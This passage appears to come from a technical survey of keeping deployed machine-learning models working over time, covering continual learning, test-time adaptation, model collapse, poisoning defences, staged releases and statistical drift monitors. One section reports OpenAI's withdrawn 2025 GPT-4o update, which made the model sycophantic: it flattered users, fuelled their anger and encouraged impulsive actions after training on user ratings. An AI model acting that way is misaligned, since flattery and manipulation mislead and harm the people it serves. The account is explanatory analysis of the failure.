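Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this with thousands of small tasks in which a network had to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy on new tasks meant the network was learning less well. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did little better than a linear model, and with some settings it did worse.

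In another experiment, a network was given new image classes five at a time and kept training on the old ones, so forgetting played little part. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to lose this advantage after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate with all 100.

Many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost any input. A penalty on large weights reduced the problem in many cases. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, also resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every step. It kept the networks able to learn throughout the experiments.

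This probably matters little for a fraud filter that is updated monthly, because it would take more than 160 years to reach 2,000 updates. With daily updates it would take about five and a half years. Li and colleagues' language model still predicted current text well throughout its 113 updates, so it showed no obvious loss of this kind. Successive months of web text are also far more alike than cats and stop signs.

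### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use from inputs that have no labels. In a method called Tent, an image classifier first makes predictions for a batch of images and computes the entropy of each one:

H = −(sum over classes c of p_c log p_c)

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class. Tent then changes the scale and shift settings in the network's normalisation layers so that the entropy falls, and moves on to the next batch.

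If most of a model's answers are already right, making it more confident can help it adjust to fog or a dusty lens. But a confident model can still be wrong. A model that labels every image a goldfish with complete certainty has zero entropy, so Tent, which works by lowering entropy, can drive a model toward such answers.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, ran adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another. Their own method resets the network to its original parameters every 1,000 steps. The average accuracies for one standard network were:

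| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Normalisation statistics recomputed for each batch | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA (restores a few random weights at each step) | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive cases) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
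| ETA with periodic resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent and CoTTA did worse than the unadapted model at every level of difficulty. ETA had looked stable on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, with 43.8% accuracy, so a short trial can miss this kind of failure. EATA held up here, but with a different network its accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for periodic resets. EATA beat periodic resets on two of the nine networks tested, by less than half a percentage point.

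Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch deserves more attention than it gets. It raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points, and errors can't build up because nothing carries over from one batch to the next.

Resets have drawbacks too. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and that a single reset interval is unlikely to suit every situation. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method had lower errors than periodic resets on several datasets, whatever the reset interval.

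*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) presents a method that resets a network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. The method restores the layers nearest the output first, because damage tends to start there. The paper reports a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard version of Press and colleagues' benchmark, but accuracy on that version was so low to begin with that most answers are probably still wrong.

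Many of these methods also assume that all the images in a batch come from similar conditions, which may not be true when conditions change quickly. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts*, avoided this problem by training a network in advance on simulated changing streams. Once deployed, the network adapts to one image at a time by training on a side task, predicting how far an image is rotated. This raised accuracy by over 3% when conditions changed quickly. Like monitors that don't use labels, methods of this kind cannot respond to concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

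### Data that the model has shaped

A fraud filter affects the records that its successor learns from. Suppose 200 of 1,000 payments of some type are fraudulent. The filter blocks 220 payments, 180 of them fraudulent, and nobody finds out which of the blocked payments were fraudulent. Of the 780 that go through, 20 (2.6%) are fraudulent. A new filter that lacks some of the old filter's inputs may then learn that this type of payment has a 2.6% risk of fraud instead of 20%, and let through fraud that the old filter blocked.

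If the new filter has all the old filter's inputs, the labelled records are still a fair guide to the kinds of payment that the old filter let through. But the new filter has no recent examples of the kinds that the old one blocked, so it has to extrapolate to them.

The bank can fix this by approving a random sample of the payments it would have blocked. If it approves 5% of them, it learns the outcome of about 11 payments, of which about 9 are fraudulent. Counting each of the 11 payments 20 times in training restores the estimated risk to 20%, on average. However, the bank loses money on the 9 fraudulent payments, and the estimate is noisy because the sample is so small.

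Predictions can also change the outcome they predict. Suppose an app predicts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. The actual time in minutes is 30 − 0.5 × the prediction, and the app retrains each week on the latest times. If the first prediction is 24, the actual times are 18, 21, 19.5 and so on, settling at 20. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the actual time is 44 − 1.2 × the prediction, the same first prediction leads to times of 15.2, 25.8, 13.1 and 28.3. Each retraining then makes the error larger, even though every model fits its training data perfectly.

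In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to cases where a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict. They proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data change little enough in response to the model, with the limit depending on the shape of the loss function. In their simulation of credit scoring, retraining converged when applicants changed their details only a little in response to the model, but not when they changed them a lot. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, because a different model might have led to better outcomes.

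### Training on model-made data

Generative models now produce much of the new text and images online, so later models may train on the output of earlier ones. Researchers call the resulting damage model collapse, but *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of the term in use, some of which conflict.

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. If a fact occurs in 0.1% of documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents leaves it out about 37% of the time. A model fitted only to that sample may never produce the fact, in which case models trained only on its output can't relearn it.

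Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and reached a perplexity of 34. They had the model write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points when they used no original data after the first round. It worsened only slightly when every round also included a random 10% of the original data, though these models also trained for twice as many passes over their data.

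Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old data remain available when new data appear. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error kept rising when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. Dataset size did not fully explain the difference, since an equally large dataset of purely model-generated text still led to worse models.

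Their calculation for linear models explains the difference. Each generation adds random error. If the new data replace the old, these errors add up in full, so the squared error after n generations is n times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the output of generation i is only about 1/i of the dataset, so it adds about 1/i² times the first generation's squared error. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that first error. After ten generations, the squared error is ten times that of the first if the data are replaced and at most about 1.55 times if they accumulate.

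Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping some original data prevented most of the damage, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result is weaker for images. Even with accumulated data, the error of a model that generates faces rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories used in the language experiment, so it didn't test whether the variety of human writing survives.

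Later work mostly concerns how much model-made data is safe. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small share of such data does harm when datasets are very large. This is consistent with a bounded error, which can still be higher than the error from real data alone. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024), perplexity rose with the share of model-made text. The average score on other tasks fell from 33.6 with 25% model-made text to 32.7 with 100%, a small drop compared with the margins of error on the individual tasks.

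*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on model-made data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives an exception in which a model trains only on another model's output but does not collapse, because the other model gets its information only from stable sources. The danger therefore comes from repeated copying without new information. A bank runs the same risk if it labels unchecked payments with its filter's own decisions.

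### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, at the time the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made a model more sycophantic. The company updates a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer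 agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI describes this as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the company reports no experiment that separates their effects, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the ratings.

The tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but the trial's measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also used in training, so a bias in the ratings could affect both. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the new version because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

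OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when measurements look good.

### Deliberate poisoning

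Some people corrupt update data on purpose, for example with fake reviews or false reports, so that the next model makes mistakes that benefit them. A few extreme records can have a large effect. If 1,000 genuine values average 50 and an attacker adds 20 values of 5,000, the average rises to 147, while the median hardly changes.

The main defences limit how much any one source can influence an update. A team can cap the number of records per account, track where data came from, and use training methods that give less weight to outliers. It can also hold new data back for inspection and test each update on trusted cases that outsiders can't alter. However, unusual records may also be the first genuine evidence of drift, and a model will adapt more slowly if a filter discards them.

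### Testing, releasing and reversing an update

A fixed regression set consists of cases with trusted answers that the team never uses for training. The team runs both the old and new models on it before every release. Li and colleagues' results show why this is useful, since the model without replay looked best on the current month's text and only tests on older months revealed what it had forgotten.

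The team should count new failures as well as compare averages. If an update fixes 2% of cases and breaks 1.5%, accuracy rises by half a point, but the broken cases may include the ones that matter most. A regression set covers only the problems that somebody thought to include, as the missing test for sycophancy illustrates. The team should therefore add each new failure it discovers to the set. It also needs a fresh sample of recent cases, because the cases in the set become outdated.

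In a staged release, a small share of users or cases gets the new model first, but the share has to be large enough to reveal a problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6%, a bank needs about 8,100 labelled payments for each version, and it may have to wait weeks for the labels. At least one of the measures used to compare the versions should be independent of the signals used in training.

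Rollback means returning to the previous model. Press and colleagues' periodic reset does this automatically, and it worked without anyone having to notice a problem. For other systems, the team has to keep the old model and the software that prepares its inputs in working order. Restoring the model doesn't clean the data collected in the meantime, so the team should label each record with the model version in use at the time. When it trains the next model, it can then leave out records that a faulty version distorted.

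## Tests of monitoring methods

A team can retrain or roll back a model in time only if it notices that quality has fallen. A monitor is a procedure that watches a deployed system and raises an alarm when its quality may have fallen. Its users care about how often it raises false alarms, what share of real declines it catches, and how long it takes to catch them. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that the usual measure of delay covers only the declines that a monitor catches. A monitor that misses every slow decline can therefore have a short measured delay.

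Monitors that infer quality without labels can react sooner than monitors that measure it directly, which have to wait for labels. Even when labels arrive promptly, error-based detectors need time to tell drift from normal variation. In supply-chain forecasting, the one in *DriftGuard* (2026) caught 92% of drifts but needed 12 days. Statistical tests needed 6 days but raised more false alarms.

### Audits and control charts

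The simplest monitor is an audit, in which people label a random sample of recent cases and count the errors. Suppose a model used to be right on 90% of cases. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of labels it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / 0.05]² ≈ 250

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The alarm goes off at about 33 errors. Smaller declines cost far more to detect, and a fall to 88% takes about 1,470 labels. The calculation also treats the old accuracy as known. If the 90% comes from a sample of the same size as the new one, each sample needs about 540 labels.

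The labeled sample has to be random. A bank that labels only the payments its customers dispute will learn the error rate on disputed payments, which may be very different from the overall rate. Because this kind of monitoring needs labels, the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes it as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time use.

A control chart updates with every new label. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, weighs two possibilities against each other, for example that the error rate is still 10% and that it has risen to 15%. Each label changes a running total by the logarithm of how much more likely that label is under the second possibility:

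wrong answer: ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405

right answer: ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057

The total never goes below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit. At an error rate of 10%, the total tends to fall by about 0.011 per label and stays near zero. At 15%, it tends to rise by about 0.012 per label until it reaches the limit.

The chart depends on the team knowing the normal error rate. If the rate has always been 13% but the team believes it is 10%, the total slowly rises and sets off an alarm although nothing has changed. The chart is also slow to detect declines smaller than the one it is set for. At an error rate of 12%, the total still tends to fall slightly. Even a correctly set chart will eventually raise a false alarm, and the limit determines how often this happens.

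A risk-adjusted chart uses a separate expected probability, p, of a positive outcome for each case. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a positive case adds ln 2 − ln(1 + p) to the running score and a negative case subtracts ln(1 + p). A positive case adds 0.60 when p is 10% but only 0.29 when p is 50%, because the outcome is less surprising. The adjustment therefore reduces false alarms when a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, provided that p accounts for how sick they are.

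### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if a team runs it once. If the team runs it on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Testing all the data collected so far at each check raises the chance less, because successive tests share much of their data. Ten evenly spaced checks with a two-sided test still raise it to about 19%, and if the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

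Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated data with a true average of 0.6 to show that repeated checks make an ordinary lower bound on the average fail more often. The bound should exceed the true average in 10% of datasets, and it did when they computed it once per dataset. When they recomputed it as data arrived, up to 1,000 values, the share of datasets in which it had been above 0.6 at some point soon passed 10%.

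A team could divide its allowed false-alarm probability among the checks. One scheme gives check number i a share of 6/(π²i²), and these shares add up to 1. With a total of 5%, the first check gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. This controls false alarms, but the later checks become so strict that they miss real declines. The scheme is less sensitive than it could be because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive checks.

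A time-uniform bound solves the problem because it holds at all times simultaneously, with a stated probability. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which is multiplied by 1.5 after each wrong answer from the model and by 0.944 after each right answer. If the error rate is 10%, the bets are fair, since 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 1. In a fair game, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. A team that raises an alarm at 20 units can therefore check after every label, for as long as it likes, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%.

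The logarithms of the bet multipliers, ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln 0.944 = −0.057, are the CUSUM steps above, but here the running total has no floor at zero. If the error rate is 15%, the money reaches 20 units after about 260 labels on average. At 20%, it takes about 90. More harmful changes generally cause faster alarms, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a bound of this kind for a related method.

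Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor that needs neither a known baseline nor a guess at the new error rate. It works as follows:

1. Measure the model's average loss on a labelled sample from before deployment, and compute an upper bound U on the true value.
2. After each new label or batch, compute a time-uniform lower bound L on the average loss since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + tolerance.

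The team splits its false alarm allowance between the two bounds. The loss must stay within fixed limits, as an error count does, and the cases must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

In one test, the monitor checked whether a network's error rate on handwritten digits had risen by 10 percentage points. Shifting and warping the digits was the only one of three distortions that was consistently harmful, although it looks milder to a person than the other two, motion blur and a zigzag line across the image. In another test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor checked how often the set left out the correct label. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm.

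The method can miss a decline that is larger than the tolerance. In the simulations, 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the baseline, and the tolerance was 5 points. In most cases, a lasting 6-point rise in error would therefore never set off the alarm, however many new labels arrived. More labels from before deployment would fix this.

Averaging from the start of monitoring also delays the response to late changes. If the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 labels and then jumps to 15%, the average passes 10% only after another 10,000 labels. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the combined monitor is only guaranteed to run for an average of at least 20 steps before its first false alarm.

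### Stretching a few labels

When labels are scarce, a second model can supply provisional ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the sequential monitor in this way. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = A + (B − C)

A is the error rate on unlabelled cases when the second model's answers are treated as correct. B is the true error rate on a small labelled sample, and C is the error rate on that sample when the second model's answers are treated as correct. For example, suppose the second model finds errors in 12% of 1,000 unlabelled payments. On 100 labelled payments, it finds errors in 13%, but the true rate is 9%. It overstates the error rate by 4 points, so the estimate is 12 + (9 − 13) = 8%.

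The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes it less precise. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply A and C by a weight, chosen from past data, that shrinks when the second model's answers carry little information. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is that of the labelled sample alone times

1 − ρ²N/(n + N)

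where ρ is the correlation between real errors and the errors that the second model finds. With 15 unlabelled cases per label and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.77, which is worth about 30% more labels. A correlation of 0.9 is worth about four times as many.

In the experiments, 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. As noise in the images increased, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without any labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the new method and the labels-only monitor raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.

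The delays were therefore 20% and 12% shorter, which is useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of these tests. Many teams would want a stricter limit, which would lengthen the delay for both methods.

The "assumption-free" false alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the second model's quality or the form of the drift, but it requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. If the bank's labelled payments are the ones that customers disputed, the correction B − C is wrong for the other payments.

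### Tests on the inputs

A team doesn't need labels to test whether recent inputs have the same distribution as older ones. A simple method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value of a feature, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new ones, and it reports the largest gap.

Images have thousands of features, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a few numbers. They tried several reductions, and the best was the set of probabilities that the deployed classifier gives to its own classes. They ran one test per class and raised an alarm if the smallest p-value was below 5% divided by the number of tests. This is the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of a false alarm in any of the tests. With two standard sets of small images, the share of shifts they detected was:

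| Size of the shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21% of all the shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were hard to detect with any method.

These tests can also detect shifts that do no harm. In one case, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. The test even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, although people usually treat the split as random.

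The problem grows with the amount of data, because a significance test checks only whether any difference exists. With 100 old and 100 new cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions reaches about 19 percentage points. With a million of each, a gap of about 0.2 points is enough. A bank with that many payments will get an alarm nearly every week, mostly for changes too small to matter.

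### The population stability index

The population stability index, common in credit scoring, measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The team divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a feature's two values split 50/50 in the training data and 70/30 after deployment. The population stability index is then 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. This is just below 0.2, a common threshold for an alarm.

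The index does not measure whether quality fell. It is 0.17 in all three of the following cases. If the model is right on 95% of both groups, its accuracy stays at 95%. If it is right on 99% of one group and 89% of the other, its accuracy starts at 94%, then rises to 96% if the first group grows to 70% or falls to 92% if the second group does.

Small batches cause false alarms. When nothing has changed and the reference data are plentiful, chance alone produces an average index of about (number of bins − 1)/(batch size). With 10 bins and batches of 50, the average is about 0.18 for every feature, so at least one of a dozen features will almost certainly pass the alarm threshold of 0.2.

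Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. It raised none with batches of 300 or more. The formula gives only 0.09 for batches of 100, which is too low to explain the alarms. Rare categories probably explain them, because the logarithm becomes very large when a bin is nearly empty.

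Singh also found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days and had a detection rate of up to 90% when people's recorded ages shifted by 20 years. The false alarm count is suspiciously low, because a test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 in 30 days even with a single feature. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results are identical with and without it. The software may have applied a correction in both cases.

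### Estimates from the model's own confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If confidence falls, accuracy has probably fallen too. Garg and colleagues used this relationship to develop average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating the error rate on new cases. They use labelled cases from before deployment to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

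Suppose a model is wrong on 800 of 10,000 labelled cases (8%), and 800 of the cases have a confidence below 0.72. If 13% of this month's cases are below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 87%. The cases below the threshold need not be the wrong ones, but the method assumes that the two totals still match after the data change.

Garg and colleagues compared estimated accuracy with true accuracy on many altered datasets. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for a version of their method that measures confidence by entropy. For comparison, it includes the model's average confidence and the rate at which two separately trained models disagree.

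| Change in the images | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same 1,000 classes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Artificial corruption of those classes | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Living things, kinds seen in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The method was the best of the three in every row, but its errors were large when the classes contained new kinds of animals or objects, probably because a network can assign high confidence to its predictions about a kind of animal it has never seen. An estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points can't be used to tell a working model from a failing one. The method will probably miss the same failure in a fraud filter when thieves adopt a pattern that closely resembles ordinary shopping.

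### Reproducing the change on labelled data

A drop in customers' recorded activity can mean that they are losing interest or that a database fault has filled their records with zeros. In the first case more customers will leave, and in the second only the records have changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, showed how much this matters for estimates of quality without labels. Their model predicted which users of a music service would cancel. They tested two established methods and measured the average error in the estimated F1 score:

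| What changed | Assume no loss | Reweight old cases | Match new cases to old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so it suits a real change in the customers. Matching assumes that the recorded inputs changed while the right answers stayed the same, so it suits a fault. Each method did worse than assuming no loss when the change had the cause suited to the other method, or when both causes occurred together.

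The proposed remedy is to reproduce both changes on old cases with known answers. If the system's logs show that a table failed to load for 40% of today's customers, the team blanks out that table's fields in 40% of the old cases. It then reweights the old cases to resemble today's customers, using only fields that the fault did not affect, runs the model on them, and compares the outputs with the known answers. To estimate how much a repair would improve the outputs, the team runs the model again with the blanked fields restored.

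With missing fields in the music data, the combined method's estimate of the F1 score was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for reweighting and 11.2 for assuming no loss. The combined method usually gave the best estimate on the other data too, but for loan defaults with missing fields, assuming no loss was slightly more accurate.

All the faults were simulated, and in the main tests the researchers gave the method information about which faults had occurred. A live system would first have to detect them. The method also assumes that customers who look alike on the unaffected fields still behave alike, which can fail when behaviour changes. In a 12-week example, it missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The labels in that example took 37 days to arrive, so a team relying on the estimate would have learned of the decline more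 than a month late.

### A simulation at two hospital trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried monitoring without labels at two British hospital trusts. They ran 1,462 stored chest X-rays through two commercial products. The system was federated, meaning the images stayed at each site and only summaries left. It tracked the images, the products' findings, and how often human readers accepted those findings.

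The system flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at one site as unusual. The count is not very informative, because the researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile, so the system would flag close to a tenth of almost any collection. The reasons for the flags are more useful. Most were visible in the image, such as a badly positioned patient or an implant, and staff can correct some of them.

The researchers monitored the findings with risk-adjusted CUSUM charts. A model used age and sex to predict how likely each product was to report a given finding, and the charts tested for a doubling or halving of the odds. Four charts raised an alarm. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. If each product had 20 findings, with two charts per finding, chance alone would produce about four alarms.

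At one site, the readers' acceptance rate didn't change over ten sessions. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to a little over 80%. The readers may have learned when to trust the product, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study had no correct answers to compare the outputs with, so its data can't show which happened. If a monitor counts a doctor's agreement as a label, the measured quality will rise when doctors accept more outputs out of habit, even though the real quality stays the same.

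The study showed that such a system can run in a hospital, with images appearing on the dashboard about 20 seconds after they arrive. Nobody compared the alarms with accuracy, so the study didn't show that they detect a loss of it. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, so the researchers lost the image and output records from the second site before they could analyse them.

### How well drift alarms predict lost quality

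Input-drift alarms seem to be a weak guide to lost quality. Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless, and the distorted digits and foggy photographs show that a visible change often has little effect. In the Ontario chest X-ray study, which used real records, a detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 while the classifier's average AUROC stayed fairly stable.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) scored detectors directly on whether they identified when models used in wireless networks needed retraining. It reports an F1 score of 0.70 for the best established detector and between 0.49 and 0.63 for the others. The paper's own two methods scored 0.94 and 0.88 with no unnecessary alarms, so better label-free detectors may be possible. However, the methods' developers ran the test themselves, and it covered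 only one field.

Leest and colleagues call the correlation between drift measures and lost performance weak, citing earlier research on how engineers work. Their own example fits this. In week 6, customer profiles failed to load for a substantial share of users, but fixing this would have improved the model very little. A faulty table of payment types mattered more. In week 12, refreshing outdated activity records would have lowered the F1 score.

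Labels don't help if the monitor still checks for any change, harmful or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas evaluated an alternative that uses betting to test whether all cases come from one unchanging distribution. It responded in much the same way to slow drift whether the drift was harmless or harmful. It missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because the data did not change after that.

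Even a fairly good monitor's alarms will often be false if real declines are rare. For example, if quality falls in 2 weeks out of 100, a monitor that catches 80% of these declines and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks will be right in only about a quarter of its alarms. None of these studies followed many deployed systems and counted how often a measured decline came after an alarm, so the share of alarms that are correct in practice is unknown.

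A drift alarm is still a good reason to collect labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new cases that a classifier rates as least like the old ones. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of cases this way was enough to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. But accuracy on these cases will often be lower than overall accuracy, so a team also needs to label a random sample to measure how much quality has fallen. Since no input-drift alarm can detect pure concept drift, the team should label some cases even in weeks without an alarm.

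### Language models as graders

Many language model outputs, such as summaries, never receive a later label that shows whether they were accurate. Teams therefore often have a second language model grade them, but the grader's errors distort the measured quality.

Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If 10% of answers are bad, it rejects 12.5% of all answers (0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%). If the share of bad answers rises to 15%, it rejects 16.25%. The rejection rate rises by only 3.75 percentage points when the share of bad answers rises by 5, so the team needs more graded answers to detect the change than it would with a perfect grader.

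A change in the grader is worse because it can hide a decline in quality. Suppose the provider updates the grader while the share of bad answers rises by half, and the new version catches only 60% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. It then rejects about 10.7% of all answers, which the dashboard shows as an improvement. Tests of GPT-4 in 2023 showed that hosted models do change in such ways, so a team should use a fixed version of the grader where it can.

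Zhang and colleagues measured how the grader's quality affects the delay before an alarm. They monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and used five other models as graders, which answered the same questions to provide provisional labels. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest grader, a model of 3 billion parameters, and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The true average error had passed the limit at step 280, so the better grader shortened the delay by about a quarter. In a separate test, the false alarm rate stayed below its target.

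Part of this gap may come from how they made the questions harder. They kept questions that another Qwen model had answered wrongly, and three of the five graders were also Qwen models. Models from the same family may well fail on the same questions, which would make them less useful as graders when quality falls. In the extreme case, a model that grades its own answers by answering again in the same way will find no errors. Zhang and colleagues did get a slightly earlier alarm from an image classifier's own labels, but only by also using its confidence.

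The graders judged answers to questions from standard question-answering tests, which is easier than judging advice or a long summary. Their error rates on those harder tasks could be much higher, but the experiments didn't measure them. The experiments also kept each grader fixed, so they don't show how quickly graders drift in use.

To check for drift, a team can keep a fixed set of answers that people have already judged and have the grader judge them again every week. If the verdicts shift by more than their usual variation, the grader has changed. This won't reveal errors on new kinds of answers, so people also need to judge a small random sample of current answers.

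The correction in prediction-powered monitoring uses such a sample. Because the team recalculates B − C from fresh human labels at every step, a grader that becomes more lenient doesn't bias the estimate, but it does make it less precise and delay the alarm. In the example above, people judging 200 current answers would find about 30 bad ones, while the updated grader would reject only about 21.

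## Current monitoring practice and the research a system's lifetime needs

Most evidence about how organisations monitor their models comes from literature reviews, workshops and interviews. Many monitoring tools exist, but few people have tested them in live use.

### Evidence for monitoring tools

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources. Of these, 37 were academic publications, and nearly all of the other 57 were preprints or the websites of monitoring tools. A method or tool appeared in 78 of the sources, with the following evidence that it works:

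| Evidence | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live use | 9 |

Half of the 78 sources are tool websites, where a formal trial would be unusual. But at most 9 of the other 39 report a test in live use. The review also left out methods that no practitioner had developed or used, however well researchers had tested them on benchmarks. The table therefore describes the tools that organisations can buy or copy, not academic research on monitoring as a whole.

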